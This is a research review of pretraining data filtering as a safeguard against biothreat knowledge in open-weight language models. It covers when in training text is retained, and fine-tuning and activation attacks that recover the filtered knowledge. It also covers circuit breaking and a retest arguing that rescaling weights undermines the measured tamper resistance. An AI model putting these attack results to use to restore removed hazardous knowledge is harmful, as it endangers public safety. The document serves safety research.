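The unfiltered model gained 4.72 points on multiple choice during annealing, while the filtered models gained 1.93 on average. About two points of the unfiltered model's gain probably came from practice with the question format, which the filtered models also had. The other 2.8 points could come from knowledge it learned from the annealing mix, but a difference this size could also arise by chance.

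The unfiltered model gained almost nothing on the cloze subset, even though its annealing mix still held the roughly 1.8 million documents that the extra-weak filter would have removed. The mix may have taught few of the tested facts. Or the model may have already learned from the web most of what it could retain at its size, in which case a filtered model might learn much more from the same documents.

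The team also tried adding false biology during annealing, hoping to make the model harder to retrain on the real thing. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the labelled WMDP papers in two ways and mixed the rewrites into the strong-filter model's annealing data. One version contained errors meant to look plausible to a non-expert; the example in the prompt describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped and budding. The other replaced the content with near-nonsense about cell parts, and its example calls the same bacterium a virus. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but otherwise they often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. Claude may also have left in some true statements, especially in the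 plausible version, since the prompt told it to preserve common knowledge. These results are hard to use as evidence about annealing itself, because the paper presents them only as a chart and EleutherAI's model list describes the treatment as post-training. They do show that a score can rise after training on text that was supposed to contain no correct advanced biology.

### The cost in general knowledge

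The team checked for side effects with MMLU and three other general tests. In PIQA, the model answers questions about everyday physical tasks. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
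| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Classifier (weak filter) | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Classifier | Blocklist | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.71 points and the weak filter by only 0.10. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so its sampling error is about 0.4 points, much smaller than WMDP-Bio's. The strong filter's loss is therefore probably more than noise, though it too comes from a single training run. Some of the loss may be intended, because MMLU includes virology, which overlaps with WMDP-Bio so much that the team left it out when they measured harmless biology separately.

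The choice of annealing filter had a clearer effect on MMLU scores than on WMDP-Bio scores. Using the classifier instead of the blocklist in annealing raised MMLU by 1.61 points with one pretraining filter and 0.75 with the other. Many of the extra documents the blocklist removed were presumably ordinary science that helps with exam questions.

Some filtered models have higher average scores than the unfiltered model, mostly because of LAMBADA. The weak-filter model's average is 1.83 points higher, and LAMBADA accounts for 1.74 of those points. Scores on this test are unusually sensitive to training format. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63.03% before annealing to 47.08% afterwards, and multiple-choice practice raised it again by nearly 10 points. The safer conclusion is that the weak filter did not visibly reduce performance on these tests.

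In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call the weak filter their most effective setup, and say that the strong filter lowers WMDP-Bio scores "a bit more" but also slightly lowers MMLU scores. The 0.48-point difference in the WMDP-Bio averages is well within the noise, so the argument for the weak filter depends on MMLU. A developer worried about the cloze scores or the dropped questions might still prefer the strong filter, since the weak-filter model scored higher on both.

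### The missing combinations

EleutherAI lists 18 models in the release, including versions with circuit breaking and checkpoints from before annealing. Every fully trained model had its data filtered in both stages or in neither. The grid shows that filtering both stages works well on this test, but the claim that a developer needs to filter both is still an inference.

The existing checkpoints nearly show what would happen if an unfiltered corpus were followed by a filtered annealing mix. The unfiltered model already scored 36.06% on cloze at the end of pretraining, almost the same as its final score. It already had the knowledge by then, so filtering the annealing mix would have helped only if training on 50 billion tokens of other text had made the model forget it.

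The opposite case, where a developer filters the web corpus but overlooks the annealing mix, matters more in practice and remains open. A model trained that way would start annealing at about 25% on cloze and could end up anywhere from there to the unfiltered model's 36%. The unfiltered model's tiny gain during annealing suggests a result near the bottom of that range. But the result could be higher, because a filtered model has more left to learn from the mix, and the mix is richer in relevant papers than the web corpus.

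Later work does not appear to have filled this gap. The closest experiment is in *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behaviour back to pieces of its training text. In one demonstration, the strong-filter model was trained on another 130 million tokens, 85% from the labelled WMDP papers and 15% from the Deep Ignorance annealing data. The software then estimated how much each token had helped with the robust multiple-choice subset. Retraining without the 10% of tokens it ranked most helpful raised the model's error measure on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when the removed tokens were random. The method evidently finds the text that matters for the test, but because most of the mix came from the WMDP papers, the result is almost no evidence of what the model would learn from the annealing data alone.

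Other researchers could run the missing experiment because O'Brien and colleagues have released both the strong-filter model from before annealing and the complete, unfiltered annealing mix. Annealing covers one-eleventh of the training tokens, so a run should take about 1,400 chip-hours on the team's hardware. It would be worth doing at least twice to see how much the scores vary between runs. On the cloze subset, a rise of about four points over the strong-filter model would be large enough to distinguish from sampling error.

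## Whether text seen late in training leaves more behind

Extra care with the annealing mix is easiest to justify if a model retains more of a document seen in the last tenth of training than of the same document seen earlier. Researchers have tested this by moving news stories, computer code and synthetic biographies to different points in training. Models usually retain more from late text, but the advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as the learning rate approaches zero. Retention also depends heavily on how often a fact appears.

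### Moving a block of training data

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the Deep Ignorance models' resistance to fine-tuning. They also tested the effect of training order on Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model from EleutherAI's open Pythia family. They trained it further on general web text and inserted a block of training on a target task at some point. For each task, they kept the block's length fixed and changed only its position. They then fine-tuned the model on fresh examples of the task and counted the updates it took to bring the loss, a measure of prediction error, down to a set level.

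In the first test, the target task was to sort news stories into four topics. The general training lasted 10,500 updates and the target block 2,000. The team tried 31 positions for the block, 350 updates apart, then another 16 within the last 1,500 updates, with five runs at each position. For the recovery step, they froze the body of the model and trained only a linear output layer until the loss reached 1.0 or 2,000 updates had passed. Guessing evenly among four topics gives a loss of about 1.39. Recovery took fewer updates as the block moved later, with a sharp drop near the end of the sequence.

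In the second test, the model had to turn structured data into sentences. The test used 5,500 general updates and a target block of 16,000, and fine-tuning changed all the weights for up to 1,500 updates. Recovery time again trended downward, but the dip was smaller and came at position 3,750. The paper presents the recovery times for both tasks only as charts, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

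Both tests used far more target data than a filter would plausibly miss. The target block made up 16% of the updates in the first test and 74% in the second. Pythia-160M had also finished its ordinary pretraining before the experiment began, so even the "early" blocks came late in its overall training. The first test measured whether the body of the model still held useful features for telling news topics apart, rather than whether the model could recall a specific fact about a virus. These results show that order can affect recovery, but they give little idea of how much order would matter for a few thousand stray biology papers.

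### A one-parameter model

Rosati and colleagues explain the effect with a model small enough to solve by hand. Its single parameter, θ, starts at zero and is the model's prediction. All *T* training examples can share the same input. One example stands for the harmful text and has the label +1 or −1, and the rest have the label 0. Each update moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current example's label.

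The harmful example therefore moves θ from zero to a distance η, and every later example shrinks that distance by a factor of 1 − η. If the harmful example is at position *i*, counting from zero, the trace left at the end of training has the size

c = η(1 − η)^(T−i−1).

With η = 0.1 and *T* = 100, a harmful example in the last position leaves a trace of 0.1. One fifty steps earlier leaves a trace of 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0005, which is almost 200 times smaller.

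This difference helps an attacker very little, though. Fine-tuning has to close the gap between θ and the harmful label, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.9995 in the second. If each fine-tuning update also closes a tenth of the gap, the late position lets the attacker reach a loss of 0.01 in 18 updates instead of 19, where the loss is half the squared gap. A long block of late target training, like those in the Pythia tests, would give a much bigger head start.

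In this model, forgetting a harmful example also differs from never having seen it, because the sign of θ still reveals whether the harmful label was +1 or −1, however faint the trace becomes. Rosati and colleagues use this to argue that two models can hold the same information about a harmful example and still take different amounts of work to retrain.

The one-parameter model probably exaggerates how completely early text disappears from a real language model. In the one-parameter model, every later example has the same input as the harmful one and directly counteracts it, whereas a web page about football may barely disturb what a real model has learned about viral vectors. The harmful example also appears only once, so nothing reinforces it. Its trace then decays exponentially, while *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that models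 forget facts according to a power law, which is steep at first and then flattens out.

Its fixed learning rate is the most important simplification for the annealing stage, where the rate falls to zero or close to it. If the rate varies, the trace becomes the rate at the harmful example's step, multiplied by (1 − rate) for each later step. Suppose the rate falls evenly from 0.1 at the first example to 0.001 at the last. The largest trace, about 0.019, then comes from an example roughly thirty steps before the end. An example fifty steps before the end leaves about 0.014, and the last example leaves only 0.001, so text can come too late under this schedule to have much effect.

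### The effect of a falling learning rate

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) measured finished models' loss on each batch of their own training text, in the order the models had trained on it. A lower loss suggests that the model retained more of the batch. They produced 600 of these loss curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Loss on early batches was about the same as on text the models had never trained on. It was lowest on batches from later in training, but rose again on the final batches when the learning rate ended close to zero.

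The explanation resembles the one-parameter model. AdamW, the usual algorithm for training language models, shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, a practice known as weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, in which update *i* counts for

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ),

where η_i is the learning rate at that update and λ is the strength of the weight decay. This is the varying-rate formula again, with ηλ in place of η. On its own, it overstates how much the model retains from early batches, because an old update becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes around it. Bergsma and colleagues added a factor that grows over the course of training, after which the predicted curves had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones.

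They also tested whether these curves show where to put valuable data. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, including 5 billion from a code-rich mix placed in a different tenth of training for each model. In one version, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. Placing the code before the drop worked best, even though the ordinary training loss fell fastest after the drop. When the learning rate declined linearly to zero, the curve reached its lowest point shortly before the end of training.

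O'Brien and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to zero during annealing, so hazardous documents in the last few updates probably had little effect, while those near the beginning or middle of the stage would have had more. The effect of the whole stage relative to late pretraining depends on how high the developer resets the learning rate, and a low enough rate could cancel out the added effect of being seen last.

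### How far late text moves domain scores

Meta's results with Llama 3, its 2024 model family, suggest that the length of the final stage matters. Meta tried annealing on the training questions of two mathematics tests and reported strong gains for the 8-billion-parameter model but none for the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's learning rate started this phase at 8 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to zero over 40 million tokens, or only about three updates. The larger model may also have had less to learn from the questions. The annealing stage in Deep Ignorance was more than a thousand times as long, so learning there cannot be ruled out on the same grounds.

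Other developers have had more success with late data. OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model trained on its curated mix for only the last 5.7% of training. Bergsma and colleagues found that this timing matches the low point their formula predicts. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (*Does your data spark joy?*, 2024) improved results by raising the share of small, specialised datasets at the end of training. The short annealing trials for Olmo 3 relied on the same effect, even though the text from each candidate source was less than a thousandth of what the 7-billion-parameter model processed in pretraining.

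A recent cybersecurity study found a larger effect. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) gave two existing Qwen models a mid-training stage of mostly cybersecurity text, followed by instruction training. Average accuracy on cybersecurity tests rose by 13.1 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team removed training text that overlapped with the tests and kept multiple-choice questions out of the synthetic data, so memorised questions or practice with the format probably do not explain most of the gain. However, some of the gain came from the instruction training, which also included cybersecurity material.

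These results show that a model can learn a lot from a late stage that concentrates on one subject, but neither MiST nor the Olmo 3 trials tested whether it would have learned less from the same text earlier in training. An annealing mix with a small hazardous residue is also very different from one that consists mainly of domain text.

There is some reason to expect that models learn technical text in particular better when they see it late in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed training from checkpoints 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a run, giving extra weight to examples that a reference model had learned at different times. The most useful examples were those the model was about to learn, so the best examples to emphasise changed as training went on. If specialised biology is among the last material a model learns, the model may learn more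 from biology papers during annealing than near the start of training. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment did not examine biology separately.

### What models forget

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on timing. The team inserted known passages, including book extracts, synthetic biographies and test questions, into ordinary training data. These passages made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus, and each appeared between 0 and 256 times, chosen at random. The team then trained six one-billion-parameter models, inserting the passages into a different quarter or half of training for each model.

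When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Checkpoints from partway through training showed that a model could learn the passages and then lose them once they stopped appearing. When the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than a model that saw the same passages spread over the whole run. This setup is closer than the Pythia tests to the case of hazardous text that a filter misses, because the inserted text was a small part of the corpus and included specific facts about people.

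*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports a similar pattern in natural training text. The method compares a model's improvement at predicting a batch it has trained on with its improvement on held-out text over the same period. In Pythia models, training on a batch had a stronger immediate effect early on, when the learning rate was high, but most of that effect later disappeared. The models retained the final batches best. The paper suggests that large early updates overwrite more of what came before than smaller late ones do.

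The main results cover the first 95,000 of the models' 143,000 training steps, a single pass through the data. On a cosine schedule, the learning rate at step 95,000 would still have been a quarter to a third of its peak. The advantage for recent batches might differ at the end of an annealing stage, when the learning rate is almost zero.

Not all studies agree that order matters. The original report on the model family, *Pythia* (2023), found that the sequences a model could recite word for word were spread almost evenly through the training data. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* attributes the disagreement to differences in the measures and statistics. Text can also influence a model's predictions even when the model can't recite it exactly.

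*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that early learning can last. The study examined passages that Pythia models could recite at the end of training. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on these passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, the model's top choice for the next token in the memorised passages was correct more than 80% of the time.

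Eichin and colleagues also found a difference between common and rare passages. Updates from other training text tended to weaken the model's memory of passages that appeared more than five times in the corpus, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer, other updates had little effect on average, and the model could keep them without further repetition. This evidence suggests that a hazardous detail seen only a few times early in pretraining could remain in the model until the end of pretraining. But the team selected passages that the model had retained, so the results do not show how often a model retains a typical rare document. The comparison also used only 32 passages of each kind.

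*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that BERT and GPT-2, two older pretrained models, forgot new facts at first but kept them much longer after repeated study. It also found that models memorised facts faster and better after longer pretraining, which would favour text seen late in training. However, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found no significant improvement of this kind from training on more data, so it is still unclear whether the annealing stage has this advantage.

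Further training can also bring back forgotten text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), a model stopped reproducing certain email addresses, then began reproducing them again after further training on text with overlapping word sequences. Harmless papers in an annealing mix might likewise revive knowledge of biology that the model had learned earlier from web pages the filter missed. This analogy is loose, because recovering an exact string is different from recalling a scientific mechanism.

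### A small residue in the annealing mix

None of the studies described here varied when in training a model saw biothreat text, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Any estimate of the effect of the little that filtering misses must therefore rely on evidence about other material and on the amounts of text involved.

The extra-weak filter removed a little over twice as many documents from the Deep Ignorance pretraining corpus as from the annealing mix. For the two stages to contribute equally, each such document in the annealing mix would have to leave a little over twice as much in the model as one seen in pretraining. Measured in estimated tokens, the ratio is almost five to one. The *Hubble* results make an advantage of that size for late text conceivable, though the unfiltered model's nearly flat cloze score during annealing is weak evidence against it.

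Pretraining can also repeat data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to web pages with high quality scores, and in one example they included the top 5% seven times. If a filter missed a well-written technical page in that group, the model would train on it seven times. A developer who repeats selected web pages should screen them as strictly as the annealing mix.

Copies of the same fact are closer together in a smaller corpus. A fact that appears in ten documents comes up about once every 5 billion tokens in a 50-billion-token annealing mix, compared with once every 50 billion in the Deep Ignorance pretraining corpus. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised text repeated the same number of times better in a 100-billion-token corpus than in a 500-billion-token one. Their larger models also needed fewer repetitions, so hazardous text that remains after filtering and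 has no visible effect on a small model could matter more in a large one.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 1% of the documents the weak filter's classifier cleared contained proxy knowledge. Together with the refill, that would be up to 83,000 documents, or about 46 million tokens at the mix's average length. This is 0.09% of the annealing mix, close to the share of inserted text in *Hubble*. But Wei and colleagues repeated some of their passages up to 256 times, and much of what their models memorised depended on that repetition. Most documents that a filter misses would differ from one another, so a model would probably retain points that many of them share and few of the details that appear in only one.

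Text can reinforce a fact without repeating it word for word. Wei and colleagues also trained models on varied paraphrases of the biographies, and these models could still answer questions about the people described. An abstract, a lecture and an exam question that explain the same mechanism could therefore reinforce the same knowledge, even if a search for duplicate text would not connect them, so removing exact duplicates from an annealing mix would give only limited protection.

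A hazardous document probably matters more near the start or middle of annealing than early in pretraining, though by an unknown and perhaps modest factor. This is a reason to filter the annealing mix more strictly, and the mix is small enough that checking it takes little effort. It is not evidence that a few isolated documents would restore most of the knowledge removed from the web corpus.

A developer who does not want to discard borderline papers could move them to the beginning of pretraining. Wei and colleagues recommend this order for sensitive text in general, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* suggests something similar for text that a developer wants the model to train on but not memorise. For an open-weight model, moving the papers is a weaker safeguard than removing them, because an attacker can continue the training, and knowledge that no longer appears in the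 model's answers may still be easier to restore than knowledge it never had.

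## How resistance to fine-tuning was measured, and how the result was challenged

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it further on the kind of text that the filter removed. To test filtering against this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, while a safeguard added after training soon failed. Rosati and colleagues later retested two of the released models and called the filtered model's resistance an artifact of the numerical form of its weights. Their experiment shows that the speed of recovery depends on more than what a model knows, but it does not support a conclusion that broad.

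### What counted as success

In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores lower on WMDP-Bio after an attack than the unfiltered model does without one. Before any attack, the strong-filter and weak-filter models scored about 8 to 9 points below the unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice subset and about 10 to 12 points below it on the cloze subset. A filtered model would therefore still count as tamper-resistant if an attack recovered most of those points.

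The unfiltered model is also a fairly weak baseline. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, without trying to match the best open models of its size. If a filtered model stays below this baseline, some of the filter's effect has lasted, but the model may still know more than a biosecurity expert would judge safe.

### The attacks and the rival safeguard

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 labelled WMDP papers. They went through the papers twice, totalling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). They ran the attack four times and averaged the results. Two runs adjusted all the weights, and two trained only small matrices added to the model, which takes less compute. Mixing harmless text into the papers did not make the attack stronger.

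Since the test questions came from the same collection, these papers are close to the best material an attacker could have for this test.

The team also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This simulates a company adapting a model to its own documents, or an attacker who has no relevant biology papers. A safeguard that fails this test offers almost no protection once the weights are public.

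In an attack on internal activations, the attacker adds a disturbance to the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a question, without changing the weights. The team searched for a single disturbance that helped the model answer 32 questions they had set aside, then measured its effect on the WMDP-Bio scores. They repeated this three times.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small added matrices at six of the model's 32 layers. The training aims to leave activations from harmless text unchanged and to turn those from harmful text at right angles to their original direction, which scrambles the information that later layers need. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the activations to provoke unwanted answers and train the model to behave well anyway.

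O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant method available in an earlier comparison. They left out TAR, a well-known alternative that takes a lot of compute to run. Earlier studies had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

### How the models held up

When fine-tuned on the labelled papers, the circuit-broken model returned to the baseline after a small part of the full attack. The filtered models also improved, but were still noticeably below the baseline at the end. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. The paper presents the results as curves, and the tenfold figure refers to how much fine-tuning each safeguard withstood, not the difference in scores.

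The strong-filter and weak-filter models both met the definition of success, so the more lenient annealing filter did not make the model fail. No tested model combined a filtered web corpus with an unfiltered annealing mix, so the tests can't show how quickly an attacker could bring out knowledge that a model learned only during annealing.

The WikiText results are easier to interpret. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on WikiText, which had not been chosen for its biology, so the knowledge that reappeared must already have been in the model. The filtered models' scores did not change. This comparison is good evidence that the filtered models mostly lack the knowledge, rather than failing to express it.

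Filtering did worse than one rival defense in a single case, when the team scored the activation attacks by multiple choice. The attacks were surprisingly effective against the filtered models, and the unfiltered model with both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted them better. On the cloze subset, the filtered models resisted them best. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

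Their explanation is plausible, since a disturbance fitted to 32 questions can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of others. But the attack may instead have strengthened partial knowledge that the cloze subset can miss. Applying the same disturbance to the answer options without the questions would help separate the two explanations, because knowing the tested facts would then be much less useful.

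Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection. Models with both were more resistant than models with filtering alone to activation attacks and to prompts that contained example questions with answers. Circuit breaking added little or no resistance to fine-tuning. This fits the WikiText result, since fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking and leaves a model that still lacks the filtered knowledge.

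The results may not apply to every kind of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from a separate project in which Maini and colleagues had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model needs no particular fact to be rude, and it can probably pick up such a tendency from a few examples.

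### How large the attack was

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers that also used fine-tuning to bring out dual-use biology in models with at least a billion parameters. Four of those papers used 20 steps or fewer. Łucki and colleagues used the most steps, 3,000, but with only one example per step. The papers by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues used the largest datasets, with 50,000 examples or slightly more, and their longest runs lasted 500 and 1,000 steps.

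The Deep Ignorance attack used about 80,000 examples in batches of 16 for 10,000 steps, more than three times as many steps as in any of the earlier papers. Counting repeats, it processed 160,000 examples, compared with at most 64,000 before. The comparison is rough because examples differ in length and because the earlier researchers often needed only a short attack. Wallace and colleagues reported extensive fine-tuning at around the same time but didn't give the number of examples or steps.

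The attack was still tiny compared with training a model from scratch. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, roughly 0.2% of the chip-hours needed to train one of the models, though the H200s are newer than the chips used for that training. The fine-tuning text amounted to 0.06% of the training text.

The attack's 305 million tokens of biology papers were also far fewer than the roughly one billion tokens of likely proxy knowledge estimated earlier for the unfiltered annealing mix. A developer who forgot to filter that mix would expose the model to about three times as much relevant text as the attack did, though in a more diluted form. Testing a model's resistance to the attack makes little sense if its annealing data already contained more relevant text than the attack used.

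### Whether good data is what limits an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They argue that good data is harder to get. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help. Dangerous material could be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless papers.

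The cost of WMDP is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend. It included test questions and material on other hazards, which an attacker would not need. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the experts' main contribution was to select them. Once somebody has assembled and shared a dataset, other attackers can copy it almost for free, as they can a model's weights.

The team found that expert-chosen papers raised WMDP-Bio scores more than the same amount of text chosen by its classifier, which is better support for the argument. An attacker without expert help would probably have to rely on something like the classifier's selection. But the team acknowledges that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dangerous dataset relates to the harm a model trained on it could do.

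Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a different measure and found that a filtered model could catch up with an unfiltered one using very little data. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed text and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level fastest.

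The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of 16 labelled WMDP papers, which average around 6,200 tokens each. The smallest model needed about 130,000, which suggests that resistance from filtering alone does not increase with model size, at least in this range.

Sixteen papers would not necessarily undo the filtering in Deep Ignorance. A model can get better at predicting PubMed text by learning the style and vocabulary of journal articles, without learning many facts. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so it may not have been especially good at that style either. Recalling a specific fact about a virus is a harder goal, and medicine is a much broader subject than biothreats. The models were also smaller than those in Deep Ignorance. Still, the difference between 100,000 and 305 million tokens shows that a filter's apparent strength depends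 heavily on the goal set for the attacker.

Glarou and Jaggi mainly propose suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that lowered the probability the model assigned to a sample of the removed medical text. At the largest size, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. When they instead applied an existing unlearning method to the finished filtered model, the number of tokens it needed rose only to 150,000.

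As a side effect, suppression raised the largest model's loss on the correct answers to biology questions to 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The method greatly increased the amount of text an attacker would need, but 2.09 million tokens is only the length of about 335 WMDP papers, which would not be hard to collect in a subject with an open literature.

An attacker can also avoid the filtering by choosing another model. O'Brien and colleagues note that their models are less capable than other open models of similar size, most of which an attacker could use without restoring any missing knowledge. Filtering one release does little to hinder an attacker while comparable unfiltered models are freely available.

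The data argument is strongest for information that is both dangerous and hard to find. If the missing knowledge is in a few hundred public papers, the main obstacle is knowing which papers to use. If it is in no public source, filtering the web would not have removed it. Filtering could help considerably in the middle case, where the material is scattered across many obscure documents, because the model would not have already gathered it. None of the experiments measures how much dangerous biology falls into this middle group.

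### Identical outputs, different learning speeds

Rosati and colleagues question whether the original tests measured missing knowledge. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input *x* by two weights, *a* and *b*, so that its output is *abx*. The output is the same whether both weights are 1, or *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1.

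It does make a difference to training. Let η be the learning rate and *g* the slope of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent changes *a* by −η*gbx* and *b* by −η*gax*, so the output changes by approximately

Δ(*abx*) ≈ −η*gx*²(*a*² + *b*²).

The last factor is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so the same training step moves the second model's output about 50 times as far, even though nobody could have told the two models apart by asking them questions.

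Large language models allow similar changes. Rosati and colleagues rewrote some of the weights of two Deep Ignorance models without changing any output, apart from rounding error. This required no data or training, but it altered how fast the models learned during fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to study what removing information can guarantee. If a developer completely removes a harmful dataset that was drawn independently of everything else in training, the mutual information between that dataset and the finished weights is zero. They prove that this alone cannot guarantee slow recovery.

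In their counterexample, the input *x* is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is *x*, and the model outputs *ax*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The squared loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes *a* to 1 and the loss to zero.

The proof is sound, but the example leaves out what makes biology hard to relearn. In the example, the model's input already contains the answer, so the model only has to learn to repeat it. A question about a virus does not usually contain the name of the relevant mutation, so fine-tuning has to supply it. Rewriting the weights may help a model learn faster from an attacker's data, but the attacker still needs that data.

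### The retest of the released models

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and strong-filter models directly on WMDP-Bio questions. They set aside 100 of the 1,273 questions for testing and trained on the rest in one pass of 293 updates. They did this three times for each version of a model, changing the order of the training questions each time. They rewrote the filtered model's weights to make it learn faster and the unfiltered model's weights to make it learn more slowly.

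The table shows the average accuracy at the end of training, with the standard deviation over the three runs, and the median number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60%.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, unmodified | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
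| Strong filter, unmodified | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Strong filter, sped up | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

The sped-up filtered model scored 69.3% on the training questions, about the same as the unmodified unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rosati and colleagues emphasise this match. They also point out that the unfiltered model, when slowed down, learned more slowly than the unmodified filtered one. They conclude that the Deep Ignorance results on tamper resistance are "simply artifacts" of the form in which the weights were released.

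The held-out questions are the better test of whether the filtered model caught up. On these questions, the speed-up narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6, with the filtered model still behind. With only 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points. Repeating the runs does not reduce this error, because every run used the same questions. The remaining gap and much of the improvement could therefore be due to chance.

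The comparison also favors the filtered model, because only that model was sped up. Rosati and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a guarantee of resistance must hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can easily produce. By that standard, both models should be compared at their fastest, and the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again if it had also been sped up.

Slowing the unfiltered model's learning is even weaker evidence. The model scored about 53% on the full test before any fine-tuning. If the 100 held-out questions are typical, the slowed version finished about ten points below where it started. A model that merely learned slowly would have stayed near its starting score, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged this one. More importantly, making the unfiltered model slow to train does not protect it as filtering would, because an attacker who has the model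 can obtain the knowledge it already shows without fine-tuning it.

The questions are also a problem, because Rosati and colleagues drew both their training and held-out sets from the full WMDP-Bio test, which includes questions that can be answered using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer on that test scores about as high as the unmodified filtered model did after training. A model trained on more than a thousand of these questions could learn to exploit such patterns, and a model that learns faster would exploit them sooner. The rise from 45.3% to 54.0% may therefore reflect very little learning of biology. The cloze subset would have been a better choice.

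Rosati and colleagues' attack was also quite different from the one they criticise, in which O'Brien and colleagues used whole papers and about 34 times as many updates. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and their formula for the effect of rewriting the weights is exact only for that method. Other common training algorithms adjust the size of each weight's update automatically, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

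A better learning rate might have produced some of the same speed-up. In a separate experiment on a small trainable layer attached to Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues show that rescaling part of the model is exactly equivalent to changing the learning rate. The change to the Deep Ignorance models affected only some of the weights, so the equivalence there is not exact. But an attacker would normally try several learning rates, and the retest does not show how the two models compare after such a search.

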